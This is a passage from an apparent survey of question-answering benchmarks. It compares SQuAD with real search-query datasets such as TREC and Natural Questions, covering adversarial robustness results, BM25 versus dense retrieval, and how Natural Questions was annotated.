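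Researchers kept citing Jia and Liang's figures long after systems had changed. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, complained that many presented the result as a fact about neural networks in general. He collected later F1 scores on the same tests, which the table shows alongside Jia and Liang's human scores.

| Reader | Year | SQuAD | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 2017 | 93 | 89 | 80 |
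| ReasoNet ensemble | 2017 | 81 | 50 | 39 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 72 | 64 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 77 | 69 |

In two years, the error rate on both altered tests roughly halved. The weakness had shrunk, but XLNet-Base still lost 12 points under AddOneSent, where people lost about three. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, report that exact match fell from 85.5 to 68.9 under AddSent, but the model they tested, ELECTRA-base, is a pretrained model from 2020 rather than a recent system.

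Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, objected that sentences like Jia and Liang's don't occur in practice. They replaced SQuAD's passages with other versions of the same paragraphs from Wikipedia's edit history. With these versions, sixteen BERT-type models lost at most 1% of their F1 on the original SQuAD questions.

Wu and colleagues then gave large language models 234 of the questions on which such edits had caused other models to fail. OpenAI's GPT-4o included a correct answer in 93.2% of its responses with the original passages and 85.9% with the edited ones. This drop overstates the effect of the edits, partly because the questions were selected for those earlier failures. In a similar set, people could find the right answer in only 86% of the edited passages, so edits that made the answer unclear even to people might explain much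 of the drop.

Deliberately misleading text also lowered the score of GPT-4, a stronger model than BERT. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) used questions that require facts from more than one place and added whole fake paragraphs leading to a wrong answer. With four fake paragraphs, GPT-4's F1 fell from 91.1 to 77.0. This test is harder than AddSent, so the 14-point drop isn't comparable with the earlier ones.

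Language models have also continued to have difficulty declining to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with unanswerable questions, including SQuAD 2.0. Larger models were hardly better at declining, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average. These averages combine SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, which were written to look answerable, with questions that have false premises, missing details or outdated facts. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study.

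In the most recent experiment, researchers again removed text. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) included a yes/no version of SQuAD in which the model must decide whether a given sentence contains the answer to a question. OLMo 3 32B, an open language model, got 88.5% right. After the researchers deleted every noun, it kept 44% of its advantage over guessing. Since guessing would give 50%, that works out to about 67% right, which is better than most people would expect to do without the nouns.

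Talman and Chatzikyriakidis worked mostly on a task related to question answering, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote new items without the best-known clues, and all eight language models they tested got at least 93% of these right when the text was intact. On older benchmarks for the task, the same models could do fairly well even without the words a human reader would need. They don't conclude that such models can't read, but argue that the older kind of benchmark can't distinguish a system that understands the text from one that uses the clues, because both get the same score.

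## Running the same systems on both kinds of question

If scores on SQuAD-style questions overstate how well systems serve people who want information, a system should score lower on questions those people ask. Researchers have made this comparison several times since 1999. Each time, something else changed along with the questions, so the drop in score doesn't directly measure the effect of the questions.

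### TREC's move to search logs

The oldest comparison comes from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation of search technology run by NIST, the US standards agency. TREC added question answering in 1999. Systems searched a large collection of news articles and returned up to five short extracts per question, with the most likely first, and assessors judged whether any of them contained the answer.

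That first round, part of TREC-8, had 200 questions. Participants and NIST staff wrote 127 of them, and assessors wrote 49 more from the documents. Only 24 came from logs of users' questions. For TREC-9, in 2000, NIST used the logs of Microsoft's Encarta encyclopedia and the search engine Excite. The best systems had answered about 70% of the TREC-8 questions. In TREC-9 the best system, Falcon, answered about 65%, and, according to NIST's *Proceedings*, the next best answered about 42%.

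Voorhees (2001), in *The TREC Question Answering Track*, considered the top score of 65% a major advance, because real users' questions had made the task much harder. If systems had improved that much in a year, the small drop in the top score understates the difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions.

But only 186 of the 693 TREC-9 questions were exactly what users had typed, all from Encarta. The logs contained too few well-formed questions, according to NIST's *Source of Questions*, so assessors developed another 314 from ideas in the Excite log and wrote 193 rewordings of questions already in the set. They wrote these without looking at the documents, which removed the main cause of borrowed wording, and checked afterward that the collection contained an answer.

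The rewordings also gave a few questions a lot of weight. Diekema, Liu and colleagues (2000), in *Question Answering*, give the example of "Who was Jane Goodall?", which had four variants, including "What is Jane Goodall famous for?" A system that couldn't handle this question might fail five times. In total, 54 questions and their variants made up more than a third of the set.

NIST's *Changes from TREC-8 Track* lists two further differences. The document collection was larger, and the document a system cited now had to support its answer. The new rule probably mattered little, since Elworthy's *Question Answering using a large NLP System* reports scores for a Microsoft system with and without it that differ by only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

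Elworthy also ran this system on both years' questions. The score was mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 for a correct answer in first place, 1/2 for second place, and so on down to 1/5 for fifth, then averages over all questions. With extracts of up to 250 characters, the system scored 0.425 on the TREC-8 questions and 0.274 on the TREC-9 ones. Elworthy had developed it on the TREC-8 questions, so some of the drop would probably have occurred with any new set.

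Elworthy also broke the scores down by question type. On "who" questions, the score fell from 0.55 on TREC-8 to 0.30 on TREC-9, while on "when" questions it rose slightly. The answer to every TREC-8 "who" question was a name, as in "Who is the richest person in the world?", and Elworthy had written his rules accordingly. TREC-9 added questions such as "Who is Desmond Tutu?", which need a description as the answer. The users' questions therefore included a common kind that the TREC-8 question writers had left out, but they weren't harder for every question type.

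### A later test with the same problem

The questions changed in a similar way in QAst, an evaluation in which systems answered questions using transcripts of speech. In 2008 the evaluators wrote the questions from the documents, but in 2009 native speakers read an excerpt and asked about related things it didn't cover. *A question–answer distance measure to investigate QA system progress*, by Bernard, Rosset and colleagues, reports the accuracy of their own systems on both sets.

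| Language | 2008 system, 2008 questions | 2009 system, 2008 questions | 2009 system, 2009 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 33% | 52% | 27% |
| French | 45% | 50% | 28% |
| Spanish | 33% | 56% | 36% |

The 2009 systems scored 20 to 25 points lower on the new questions than on the 2008 ones. But the team had used the 2008 questions to develop these systems, so the scores in the middle column are too high. It is fairer to compare the first and last columns, where each system was presumably tested on questions it hadn't been tuned on. On that comparison, the English score falls by 6 points and the French by 17, while the Spanish rises by 3. If the 2009 systems were better, as the team intended, this comparison understates the difficulty of the new questions.

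Bernard and colleagues suspected that the answers to the new questions lay further from the words used in the questions. The average distance rose from 97 words to 136 in English and from 45 to 143 in French. In Spanish it fell from 381 to 22, yet the 2009 system still did worse on the new questions, so distance can't be the whole explanation.

### Two ways to find a passage

By 2019, researchers could compare several large datasets, and they did so in open-domain question answering, where the system gets no passage and must find evidence in a large collection. A component called a retriever picks out promising passages, and another called a reader then marks an answer in one of them.

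The standard retriever was BM25, a formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. For every question word that appears in a passage, BM25 adds:

weight × count × (k + 1) / (count + k × L)

Rarer words have a higher weight. The count is how often the word occurs in the passage. L is 1 for a passage of average length and greater than 1 for longer passages, which would otherwise match more words by chance. The constant k limits how much repeating a word raises the score. If k is 0.9, a word that occurs once in an average-length passage adds its weight, and a word that occurs twice adds about 1.3 times its weight.

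BM25 doesn't match synonyms. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" A passage that answers it mentions "the villain Sauron", but BM25 doesn't count "villain" as a match for "bad guy".

A learned retriever can make that connection. One neural network turns the question into a vector, or list of numbers, and another does the same for each passage. The retriever scores each passage by taking the dot product of the two vectors, which means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. Training adjusts the networks so that questions get high scores with passages that answer them, whatever words the passages use.

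Lee and colleagues built such a retriever with vectors of 128 numbers. They first trained it to match a sentence to the passage it came from. In 90% of cases they deleted the sentence from the passage, so the retriever had to learn more than word matching. They then trained it on questions and answers from each dataset and compared it with BM25. They paired both retrievers with the same type of reader, which received the five top-ranked blocks of text out of 13 million from Wikipedia.

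Three of the five datasets contain questions from people who didn't know the answer. Natural Questions, limited here to questions with short answers, came from Google users' searches, and WebQuestions came from Google's search suggestions. CuratedTrec came from the TREC evaluations, which included questions from search logs. The table shows exact match on the test sets.

| Dataset | Writer knew the answer | Writer saw the passage | BM25 | Learned retriever | Difference |
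|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | No | No | 26.5 | 33.3 | +6.8 |
| WebQuestions | No | No | 17.7 | 36.4 | +18.7 |
| CuratedTrec | No | No | 21.3 | 30.1 | +8.8 |
| TriviaQA | Yes | No | 47.1 | 45.0 | −2.1 |
| SQuAD | Yes | Yes | 33.2 | 20.2 | −13.0 |

Lee and colleagues concluded that learned retrieval is crucial when the question writer is looking for information, while word matching is enough when the writer already knows the answer. For the Natural Questions example "how many senators per state in the us", the system using BM25 took its answer from a passage about Georgia's state constitution, which allows 56 senators. The learned retriever found the passage that gives each state two. It did worse when an exact name mattered. For a question about when the book *Diary of a Wimpy Kid: Double Down* came out, the system using it gave the date of an earlier book in the series.

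Question writers for both TriviaQA and SQuAD knew the answers, but only SQuAD's writers saw the passage. If only knowing the answer mattered, the two datasets should give similar results. BM25's lead was 2 points on TriviaQA and 13 on SQuAD, which suggests that seeing the passage has a large effect of its own.

### SQuAD's few articles

Another explanation for the 13 points is that SQuAD's questions all come from 536 articles, so a retriever trained on SQuAD learns a lot about a tiny part of Wikipedia. BM25 isn't trained, so it can't pick up this bias.

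Lee and colleagues' scores show that it matters whether the learned retriever has trained on the articles that the questions come from. SQuAD's official test set is secret, so they tested on its public development set and held out a random tenth of the training questions for development. Nearly all of these held-out questions must therefore come from articles that the retriever had trained on. On them, BM25 led by only 1.6 points, 28.1 to 26.5. On the test questions, which come from other articles, the learned retriever's score fell to 20.2 while BM25's rose to 33.2.

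Neither result isolates the effect of the wording. The 1.6-point gap is probably smaller than that effect, because the learned retriever had an advantage on familiar articles. The 13-point gap is probably larger, because the retriever's narrow training hurt it elsewhere. Lee and colleagues advised researchers to stop using SQuAD for this kind of experiment.

Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever, DPR, used larger vectors and skipped the sentence-matching stage. They trained it to distinguish the right passage from passages that answered other questions and from one that BM25 ranked highly but that didn't contain the answer. They measured how often at least one of the 20 top-ranked passages contained the answer.

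On Natural Questions, DPR scored 78.4% and BM25 59.1%. DPR also scored higher on WebQuestions, CuratedTrec and TriviaQA, where it led 79.4% to 66.9%. BM25 stayed ahead only on SQuAD, by 68.8% to 63.2%. The TriviaQA result shows that word matching isn't always enough when the question writer knows the answer. That part of Lee and colleagues' conclusion depended on the retriever they had in 2019.

The size of the leads is less certain. *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever* (2021) got better results from BM25 than Karpukhin and colleagues had, so DPR's advantage may be smaller than they reported.

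Karpukhin and colleagues suggest the same two reasons for the SQuAD result, shared words and too few articles. Another of their experiments helps separate the two, although they didn't set out to do so. They trained a version of DPR on the other four datasets, without SQuAD. This version scored only 51.6% on SQuAD, 17 points behind BM25, even though SQuAD's small set of articles couldn't have biased its training.

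When Karpukhin and colleagues trained DPR on Natural Questions alone, it beat BM25 by about 15 points on both WebQuestions and CuratedTrec, whose questions also come from people seeking information. The version trained on four datasets did poorly on SQuAD, which wasn't one of them. Since DPR can do well on datasets it hasn't trained on, SQuAD's questions themselves probably favor BM25. The obvious reason is that they share words with the passages, though their many specific names and phrases may also help a method that matches words exactly.

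This is the clearest case of SQuAD results being a poor guide to performance for real users. A developer who chose a retriever by those results would have picked BM25, which was much worse on Google queries. However, Karpukhin and colleagues note that many SQuAD questions make little sense without the accompanying paragraph.

### Word matching in real queries

Matching words is useful for real questions as well as artificial ones. When Lee and colleagues gave their retriever no training in word matching during the first stage, by always deleting the sentence from its passage, the retriever's score on Natural Questions fell by almost 10 points.

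*What Are You Token About?* (2022) examined the vectors of DPR, a retriever that can match by meaning, by translating them back into words. For 71% of the questions from Natural Questions, the word or word fragment most strongly represented in the question's vector appeared in both the question and the correct passage. DPR therefore still relies heavily on shared words, even with real queries.

*Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) trained a learned retriever to imitate BM25's rankings. On SQuAD, its agreement with BM25 was about 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.08 for DPR. Lee and colleagues had attributed their SQuAD result partly to the difficulty of representing every word in a short vector. That difficulty now looks like a limit of the early retrievers, so later ones may not show the same split between SQuAD and the other datasets.

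### Giving the system the right paragraph

Tests of DocReader, a neural reader from 2017, offer evidence on whether real questions are harder to answer once a system has the right text, which search experiments can't show. Google's team tested it on Natural Questions, giving it the paragraph that contained the answer, and it scored 57.7 on NQ F1, the dataset's own measure. On SQuAD it had scored about 79 F1 and 70 exact match.

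The system's NQ F1 of 57.7 is best compared with its SQuAD exact-match score of 70, which makes the gap about 12 points, instead of the 21 points given by its SQuAD token F1 of 79. Token F1 gives partial credit, while NQ F1 counts an answer only if it exactly matches an annotated one. NQ F1 combines precision (the share of the system's answers that are right) and recall (the share of answerable questions that it gets right). On the original SQuAD, every question has an answer and the system always gives one, so precision and recall would both equal exact match.

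Some of those 12 points probably reflect the annotations. Natural Questions annotators often disagreed about the answer, so DocReader must have lost points for some reasonable choices, though it is hard to say how many.

A newer model, BERT, gives a similar result. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, trained copies of BERT on different datasets and scored them all with SQuAD's token F1. They reduced Natural Questions to finding the short answer in the right paragraph. On questions that had an answer, BERT scored 78.5 on SQuAD 2.0 and 70.6 on Natural Questions.

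Removing the paragraph made a much bigger difference. DrQA combined DocReader with a Wikipedia search. Lee and colleagues list DrQA's exact match on SQuAD questions as 27.1 when it read five articles, 43 points below DocReader's score with the right paragraph. The questions were still SQuAD's, with words borrowed from the original paragraphs. Scores also fell for later systems, and Karpukhin and colleagues cite a drop from above 80 to below 40.

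Part of this loss comes from questions that depend on their paragraph, like the one about the Automobile Club and "the divide". But for systems of that period, the missing paragraph seems to have mattered far more than who asked the question. Search engine users don't supply the paragraph, so a SQuAD score would have been a poor guide to their experience even if they had asked SQuAD's questions.

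### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Sen and Saffari also tested each copy of BERT on datasets it hadn't been trained on. The table gives F1 scores, with unanswerable questions included. In NewsQA, workers wrote questions after seeing only a news story's headline and summary. In QuAC, workers questioned a partner about a Wikipedia article.

| Trained on | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on Natural Questions |
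|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 48.7 |
| Natural Questions | 53.5 | 73.5 |
| TriviaQA | 49.8 | 42.1 |
| NewsQA | 52.1 | 41.7 |
| QuAC | 39.4 | 33.8 |

On Natural Questions, the model trained on SQuAD scored 25 points below the model trained on Natural Questions. When both were tested on SQuAD, the SQuAD-trained model led by 22 points. These results fit better with two different tasks, each with its own patterns to learn, than with SQuAD being an easier version of the same task. If SQuAD were only easier, training on real queries should have prepared a model well for it.

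One of these habits is deciding when to decline to answer. The model trained on Natural Questions scored 53.5 on SQuAD 2.0, barely better than the roughly 50 that a program would get by always declining. Its score may reflect when it declined more than how well it found answers.

Of the four models trained on other datasets, the SQuAD model did best on Natural Questions. It beat the NewsQA model by 7 points, even though NewsQA's question writers hadn't read the articles they asked about. NewsQA uses news stories instead of Wikipedia, and its texts are much longer, which may explain the gap. The result still counts against the idea that training on SQuAD is especially poor preparation for real queries.

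Sen and Saffari found a shared weakness across the datasets. When a question had more words in common with its text, more of the five models got it right if it was answerable, but fewer correctly declined if it was not. Real queries also allowed shortcuts, since the model trained on Natural Questions kept 68% of its full score on that dataset when given only the first word of each question.

Other habits came directly from SQuAD 2.0's workers. Sen and Saffari negated questions, changing "Who was the Norse leader" to "Who wasn't the Norse leader", and measured how often the models still gave the original answer. The model trained on Natural Questions scored 68.9 against the original answers, so it mostly ignored the change. The model trained on SQuAD 2.0 scored only 2.0, probably because it had learned to decline any question containing "n't" rather than to understand negation. In its training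 data, 85% of such questions had no answer. The same rule would fail a user who asked a negative question that could be answered.

### Whether the test set or the text is to blame

Systems score lower on real queries than on SQuAD, but little of that gap can come from developers tuning them to SQuAD's test set, since scores hardly changed on Miller and colleagues' new Wikipedia questions.

Miller and colleagues also had crowdworkers write SQuAD-style questions about other kinds of text. The systems' average F1 fell by 3.8 points on *New York Times* articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon product reviews, while people's scores hardly changed. The workers could still see the passage as they wrote, so scores can drop sharply on a different kind of text even when the questions are collected the same way.

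This makes some of the other comparisons harder to interpret. *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (2019) found that strong SQuAD models did poorly on TriviaQA, QuAC and two other datasets without further training, but those datasets differ from SQuAD in their texts and tasks as well as in how people wrote the questions. On NewsQA, Sen and Saffari's SQuAD-trained model scored 19 points below the NewsQA-trained one, about as much as Miller and colleagues' systems lost when tested on Amazon reviews. SQuAD and Natural Questions both use Wikipedia, so the kind of text is much less likely to explain the differences between them.

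## How Natural Questions was built

Google released Natural Questions in January 2019. In the paper that introduced it, *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019) argue that a lack of suitable data has held back question answering. Datasets of real search queries avoided SQuAD's problem of questions that borrowed wording from the passages, but the English ones had other problems. WikiQA was tiny, and MS MARCO's answers were free prose, which is hard to score automatically.

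Natural Questions reversed SQuAD's procedure by starting with the questions. It took questions that people had already typed into Google, found a Wikipedia page for each, and had other people look for the answer on that page.

### Choosing the queries

Most search engine queries aren't phrased as questions. *Analysis of Long Queries in a Large Scale Search Log* (Bendersky and Croft, 2009) examined about 15 million queries to Microsoft's MSN search engine and found that 90.3% had four words or fewer. Even among queries of five to twelve words, only 7.5% began like a question, with a word such as "what" or "did". Most of the rest were strings of keywords, such as "persian rug dealers in austin texas". *Questions vs. Queries in Informational Search Tasks* (White, Richardson and Yih, 2015) found that in a later Microsoft log, about 10% of queries sought something particular about a topic, but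 people phrased only 3.2% as questions.

Google's team therefore had to filter its log heavily. It kept only queries of at least eight words that several users had sent within a short time. Requiring several users presumably protects privacy, since a query that several people typed is unlikely to identify any of them. The team then sampled queries that matched at least one of five patterns. Two of these use a "categorical noun phrase", the paper's term for a phrase that names a type of thing, such as "comedian" (the paper's example).

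| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| 1a. "Who", "when" or "where", then a form of "do" or a verb like "can" | where does the nature conservancy get its funding |
| 1b. "Who", "when" or "where", then a form of "be" or "have", with another verb later | who is the song killing me softly written about |
| 2. "Who", then any verb except a form of "be" | who owned most of the railroads in the 1800s |
| 3. Several named things, plus an adjective, adverb, verb or determiner (such as "the") | – |
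| 4. A categorical noun phrase straight after a preposition or relative clause | how far is chardon ohio from cleveland ohio |
| 5. A categorical noun phrase at the end, and no preposition or relative clause | american comedian on have i got news for you |

The last two examples don't seem to fit their patterns. The query about Chardon and Cleveland names two places and includes the adverb "far", so it fits the third pattern better. The query about the comedian contains two prepositions, which the fifth pattern excludes. The paper's numbering is probably wrong.

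Kwiatkowski and colleagues set an eight-word minimum for queries because longer queries are more complex, and so a harder test of language understanding. An examiner might choose questions for the same reason. The questions are real, but the team didn't try to make them typical. Queries phrased as questions averaged 7.4 words in White and colleagues' log, so the minimum excludes many ordinary ones. When the team checked longer queries by hand, they found that the patterns caught most questions except those beginning with "how to".

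### Finding a page for each question

The team ran each selected query through Google and kept it only if a Wikipedia page appeared in the top five results. If several appeared, the team gave annotators the highest-ranked one.

Crowdworkers wrote SQuAD's questions from the text, so the questions were always about something in it. Natural Questions pairs each question with a page that a search engine would have offered the person asking, and that page may cover the right subject without containing the answer. For "why does queen elizabeth sign her name elizabeth r", Google found a page called "Royal sign-manual", the formal term for a monarch's signature. The people who typed the question probably didn't know that term, but a crowdworker writing questions from the page would have seen it in the title and might well have used it.

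This step has its own bias, of the kind Lee and colleagues warned about, because questions that Google couldn't match to Wikipedia never reached an annotator. The team chose Wikipedia because it is an important source of facts and, in their view, similar in style to other factual websites, but they acknowledge the choice may introduce biases.

Annotators received the whole page, including its tables and lists, and not just one paragraph as in SQuAD.

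### The three stages of annotation

About 50 annotators did the work, spending an average of 80 seconds on each question. One person took a question through all three stages.

The annotator first sees only the question and judges whether it is good or bad. A good question asks for a fact and can be answered with a name or similar item, or with an explanation. A bad question is ambiguous or incomprehensible, asks for an opinion, clearly assumes something false, or isn't clearly a request for facts. The question about the queen's signature is good, and so is "what color was john wilkes booth's hair".

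Annotators judge each question before they see the page, so they can't accept an unclear question just because the page explains it. Some SQuAD questions would fail this test, such as the one asking which other AAA club "chose to simplify the divide". But some questions typical of people seeking information also fail, because the people asking may be vague or mistaken about the facts. These questions stay in the dataset, and the correct response to them is to give no answer.

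If the question is good, the annotator looks on the page for the long answer, which is a paragraph, table, list or list item containing everything a reader needs to work out the answer. If several qualify, the annotator should choose the earliest. If none does, the annotator marks "no answer", even when the page has all the necessary information spread over several paragraphs.

For the question about Booth, the annotator chose a paragraph about his looks and acting, which mentions that he "had jet-black hair". That paragraph shares the words "Booth" and "hair" with the question but doesn't contain "color". For the question about the queen, the annotator chose a paragraph explaining that monarchs sign with their name followed by R, for *Rex* (king) or *Regina* (queen).

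Asking for the long answer makes a system identify its evidence. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that the information justifying a short answer only has to surround it, not be part of it. For example, a reader given the short answer "jet-black" needs the surrounding paragraph to know whose hair it describes.

Kwiatkowski and Collins (2019) argued in *Natural Questions*, their announcement of the dataset, that finding the long answer takes deeper understanding than finding the short answer inside it. The team's results don't clearly support this. On questions with both kinds of answer, their system scored 68.0 at finding the long answer, while DocReader scored 57.7 at finding the short one inside it. The need for an exact match may explain much of the gap, so the comparison doesn't settle which task needs more understanding.

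**Is there a short answer?** Finally, the annotator marks the name, date or phrase within the long answer that answers the question, or several if the question calls for a list. The annotator can also choose "yes", "no" or no short answer. For the Booth question, the short answer is "jet-black". The annotator marked none for the question about the queen because it asks for an explanation. Another annotator might have accepted "Regina (Queen)". Such disagreements are one reason the team collected five annotations for each test question.

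### What 80 seconds allows

Annotators can't have read every word of a page, although Kwiatkowski and Collins say they read through the entire page "as they would if the question had been theirs". *A Study on Efficiency, Accuracy and Document Structure for Answer Sentence Selection* (2020) gives an average of about 31 paragraphs per page and 99 words per paragraph, or roughly 3,000 words before counting tables and lists. Reading that much at 250 words a minute would take 12 minutes. Bad questions lower the average time because annotation of a bad question ends at the first stage, but only one question in seven was bad. Even if those took no time, the others would have averaged just 93 seconds.

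The annotators must have skimmed the page or searched it for likely words. People do this with their own search results, so the procedure is fairly realistic. But annotators could miss answers this way, especially ones far down a long page, so some of the "no answer" labels are probably wrong.

### The finished dataset

The table shows how the training questions turned out.

| Outcome | Share of questions |
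|---|---|
| Bad question | 14% |
| Good question, no answer | 37% |
| Long answer only | 13% |
| Long answer and short answer | 35% |
| Long answer and yes/no | 1% |

Annotators found a long answer for 49% of all questions and 57% of the good ones. They therefore found no suitable answer to 43% of the clear, factual questions, even on the top-ranked Wikipedia page. Of the long answers, 73% are paragraphs, 19% are whole tables, and most of the rest are lists or list items.

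The training set has 307,373 questions, each annotated by one person. The development set has 7,830 questions, and the test set, which Google keeps private, has 7,842. Five people annotated each question in these two sets. At 80 seconds each, the annotations would take about 8,600 hours, or around a month of full-time work for each of the 50 annotators. *Summary-Oriented Question Generation for Informational Queries* (2020) counts 152,148 training questions with an answer, which is more than the total number of questions in the original SQuAD.

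The team divided the questions at random among the training, development and test sets, whereas SQuAD's designers divided the articles. As a result, 79% of the pages in the Natural Questions development set also appear in the training set, with different questions.

Only 1% of the questions are yes/no questions, compared with 10% in the English part of TyDi QA, probably because of the filters. The first two patterns only accept queries beginning with "who", "when" or "where", so a query like "can you make and receive calls in airplane mode" had to match one of the other three. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *BoolQ*, later used the same procedure but selected queries that began with words such as "is", "did" and "can". They collected another 13,000 questions with yes/no answers, so Google's log evidently contained many of them.

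### Why the unanswered questions stayed in

Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept the 51% of questions with no answer because they consider deciding whether to answer a core part of question answering. Dropping these questions would have made the dataset simpler to use, but a system that always picks an answer from the page will often mislead the person asking.

About half of SQuAD 2.0's test questions are also unanswerable, but Rajpurkar and colleagues got that proportion by leaving out articles for which they had collected no unanswerable questions. In Natural Questions, the proportion depends on how often the filtered queries were unclear and how often annotators found no answer on the page.

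Kwiatkowski and colleagues argue that systems can recognise deliberately unanswerable questions with little reasoning. The "n't" shortcut that Sen and Saffari found gives this some support. *A BERT Baseline for the Natural Questions* (Alberti, Lee and Collins, 2019) reports that by early 2019 the best systems were within 2.5 F1 points of people on SQuAD 2.0. The questions clearly hadn't stayed difficult for long, though that doesn't prove they needed little reasoning.

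Nobody wrote the unanswered questions in Natural Questions to fool a system, which removes one source of artificial clues. But the null label covers several situations: the question may be bad, the page may not contain the answer, the answer may be spread over several paragraphs, or the annotator may have missed it. A system tested on Natural Questions only has to return null in each case, whereas someone using a search engine would want to rephrase the question in the first, try another page in the second and keep reading in the other two.

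The unanswered questions also make training harder. BERT could process only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so Alberti and colleagues cut each page into overlapping windows, about 30 per page. Around 98% of the windows contained no answer. A model trained on all of them could be right on nearly every window by always predicting "no answer", so the researchers kept only about one in 50 of the empty windows.

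### How the procedure differs from SQuAD's

| Step | SQuAD | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | A crowdworker paid to write questions | Several Google users |
| What they have seen | The paragraph containing the answer | Usually not the page |
| Who answers | The same crowdworker, then others for the development and test sets | Annotators who didn't write the question |
| Text to search | One paragraph | A whole Wikipedia page |
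| Is an answer guaranteed? | Yes, in the original version | No |

Alberti and colleagues say that people typed the queries out of curiosity or because they needed the answer for another task, but search logs don't record motives. One query in the dataset reads "systemic lupus erythematosus is a condition that sometimes", which looks like the beginning of an exam question that students copied into Google. The students presumably wanted the answer, but a teacher who already knew it may have chosen the words. Such users had also read a text related to the question, even if it wasn't the Wikipedia page.

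Google's annotators answered questions that other people had asked. They had to guess from the text of the query what the asker wanted, and the asker never judged whether the answer was useful. SQuAD mostly avoids this problem because its workers knew what their own questions meant and highlighted the answers they had in mind.

*MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) puts the average SQuAD paragraph at 137 tokens, so a Wikipedia page is more than 20 times as long even without its tables. A system doesn't always have to search the whole page, though. Kwiatkowski and colleagues chose the first paragraph of every page and found an accepted long answer for 38% of the development questions that had one. Wikipedia articles open with a summary, and the instruction to choose the earliest suitable passage probably raised the figure further.

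Nearly every SQuAD question has an answer in its text. When Rajpurkar and colleagues collected extra answers for the development and test sets, 2.6% of the questions had at least one worker mark them as unanswerable. For a 2019 competition, Fisch and colleagues gave Natural Questions a similar guarantee by dropping every question without a short answer and supplying only the long answer as the text. In that form, the average question has 9 tokens and the average text 153, compared with 11 and 137 for SQuAD. The two tasks then look almost the same, and the main remaining difference is how people came to ask the questions.

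## How Natural Questions scores answers when annotators disagree

One query in Natural Questions is "what year did the us hockey team won the olympics". The annotators found two answers, 1960 and 1980, on the page Google supplied. *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* (Boyd-Graber and Börschinger, 2019) points out that those are the men's victories. The women won in 1998 and 2018, and the query doesn't specify ice hockey. Google's page was about the men's ice hockey team, so the annotators never had to decide which team or sport the person meant.

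Annotators can't ask the Google user what a query meant, so even careful ones can disagree about whether a page answers it, which passage answers it best, and how much of that passage to mark.

Two of the people who built Natural Questions had already written about annotator disagreement. In *A Case for a Range of Acceptable Annotations*, Palomaki, Rhinehart and Tseng (2018) argue that annotators often give different answers that all meet the task's standard, which they call "acceptable variation". They also argue that the number of annotators who choose an answer doesn't determine whether it is acceptable. In one of their examples, 15 workers labeled the relation between fungi and fungal infections in a sentence saying that fungi may cause such infections. Thirteen chose "causes" and one chose "associated with", which is vaguer but also true.

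### What four experts made of the annotations

To check the quality of their annotations, Kwiatkowski and colleagues drew a random sample of 139 in which the annotator had marked a long answer. Four of them, who had prepared the annotation guidelines, acted as experts. Each expert independently judged the question and the marked passage, then the four met to agree on a verdict. They repeated the process for short answers.

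| Verdict | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct beyond reasonable doubt | 59% | 51% |
| Correct but debatable | 31% | 33% |
| Wrong | 10% | 16% |

An answer is "debatable" if a reasonable person could be satisfied with it but could also reasonably doubt it. For the question "who was the first person to see earth from space", an annotator marked a paragraph about Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space. The experts called this answer debatable, partly because they couldn't be certain that his capsule had a window.

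Kwiatkowski and colleagues count debatable answers as correct, which gives scores of 90% for long answers and 84% for short ones. When Kwiatkowski and Collins announced the dataset, they gave only the figure that includes debatable answers, as "90% accuracy". That seems fair as a measure of usefulness, since most people who ask who first saw Earth from space would be happy with Gagarin. But the single figure doesn't show that another competent annotator could justifiably have left almost a third of the long answers unmarked.

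The study's sample also included only annotations that contained an answer. The experts never checked the nulls, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how often annotators missed an answer that was on the page.

### Twenty-five annotations per question

The team then collected 24 more annotations for each of these questions from different people. The paper reports the results for four questions. The last two columns refer to the passage that the experts judged.

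| Question | Annotators who marked any long answer | Annotators who marked this passage | Experts' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| who lives in the imperial palace in tokyo | 23 of 25 | 21 | Correct |
| when are hops added to the brewing process | 13 of 25 | 4 | Debatable |
| what did dorothy ask the wizard of oz | 9 of 25 | 6 | Wrong |
| what does the word china mean in chinese | 6 of 25 | 3 | Debatable |

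In the wider results, too, the experts nearly always judged the sampled answer correct when more than 80% of the annotators found an answer, and usually judged it wrong when fewer than 20% did. Most of the debatable answers came from questions in between. So when annotators disagree about whether the page has an answer, the cause is often real doubt about the question rather than carelessness.

Annotators who agreed that there was a long answer usually agreed on where it was. On average, the most popular choice accounted for 83% of a question's long answers, and the two most popular for 96%. One exception was a question about the material used for a bulb's filament, where annotators marked seven different passages that mention tungsten.

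Short answers varied more. The most popular one accounted for only 64% of them. The most extreme case was "where is blood pumped after it leaves the right ventricle", for which Kwiatkowski and colleagues count 11 distinct answers, all correct:

- Six people marked "to the lungs", four marked "the lungs" and four marked "lungs".
- Six preferred something more exact, such as a phrase about the pulmonary valve and the arteries leading to each lung.
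- Five decided that the passage had no adequate short answer.

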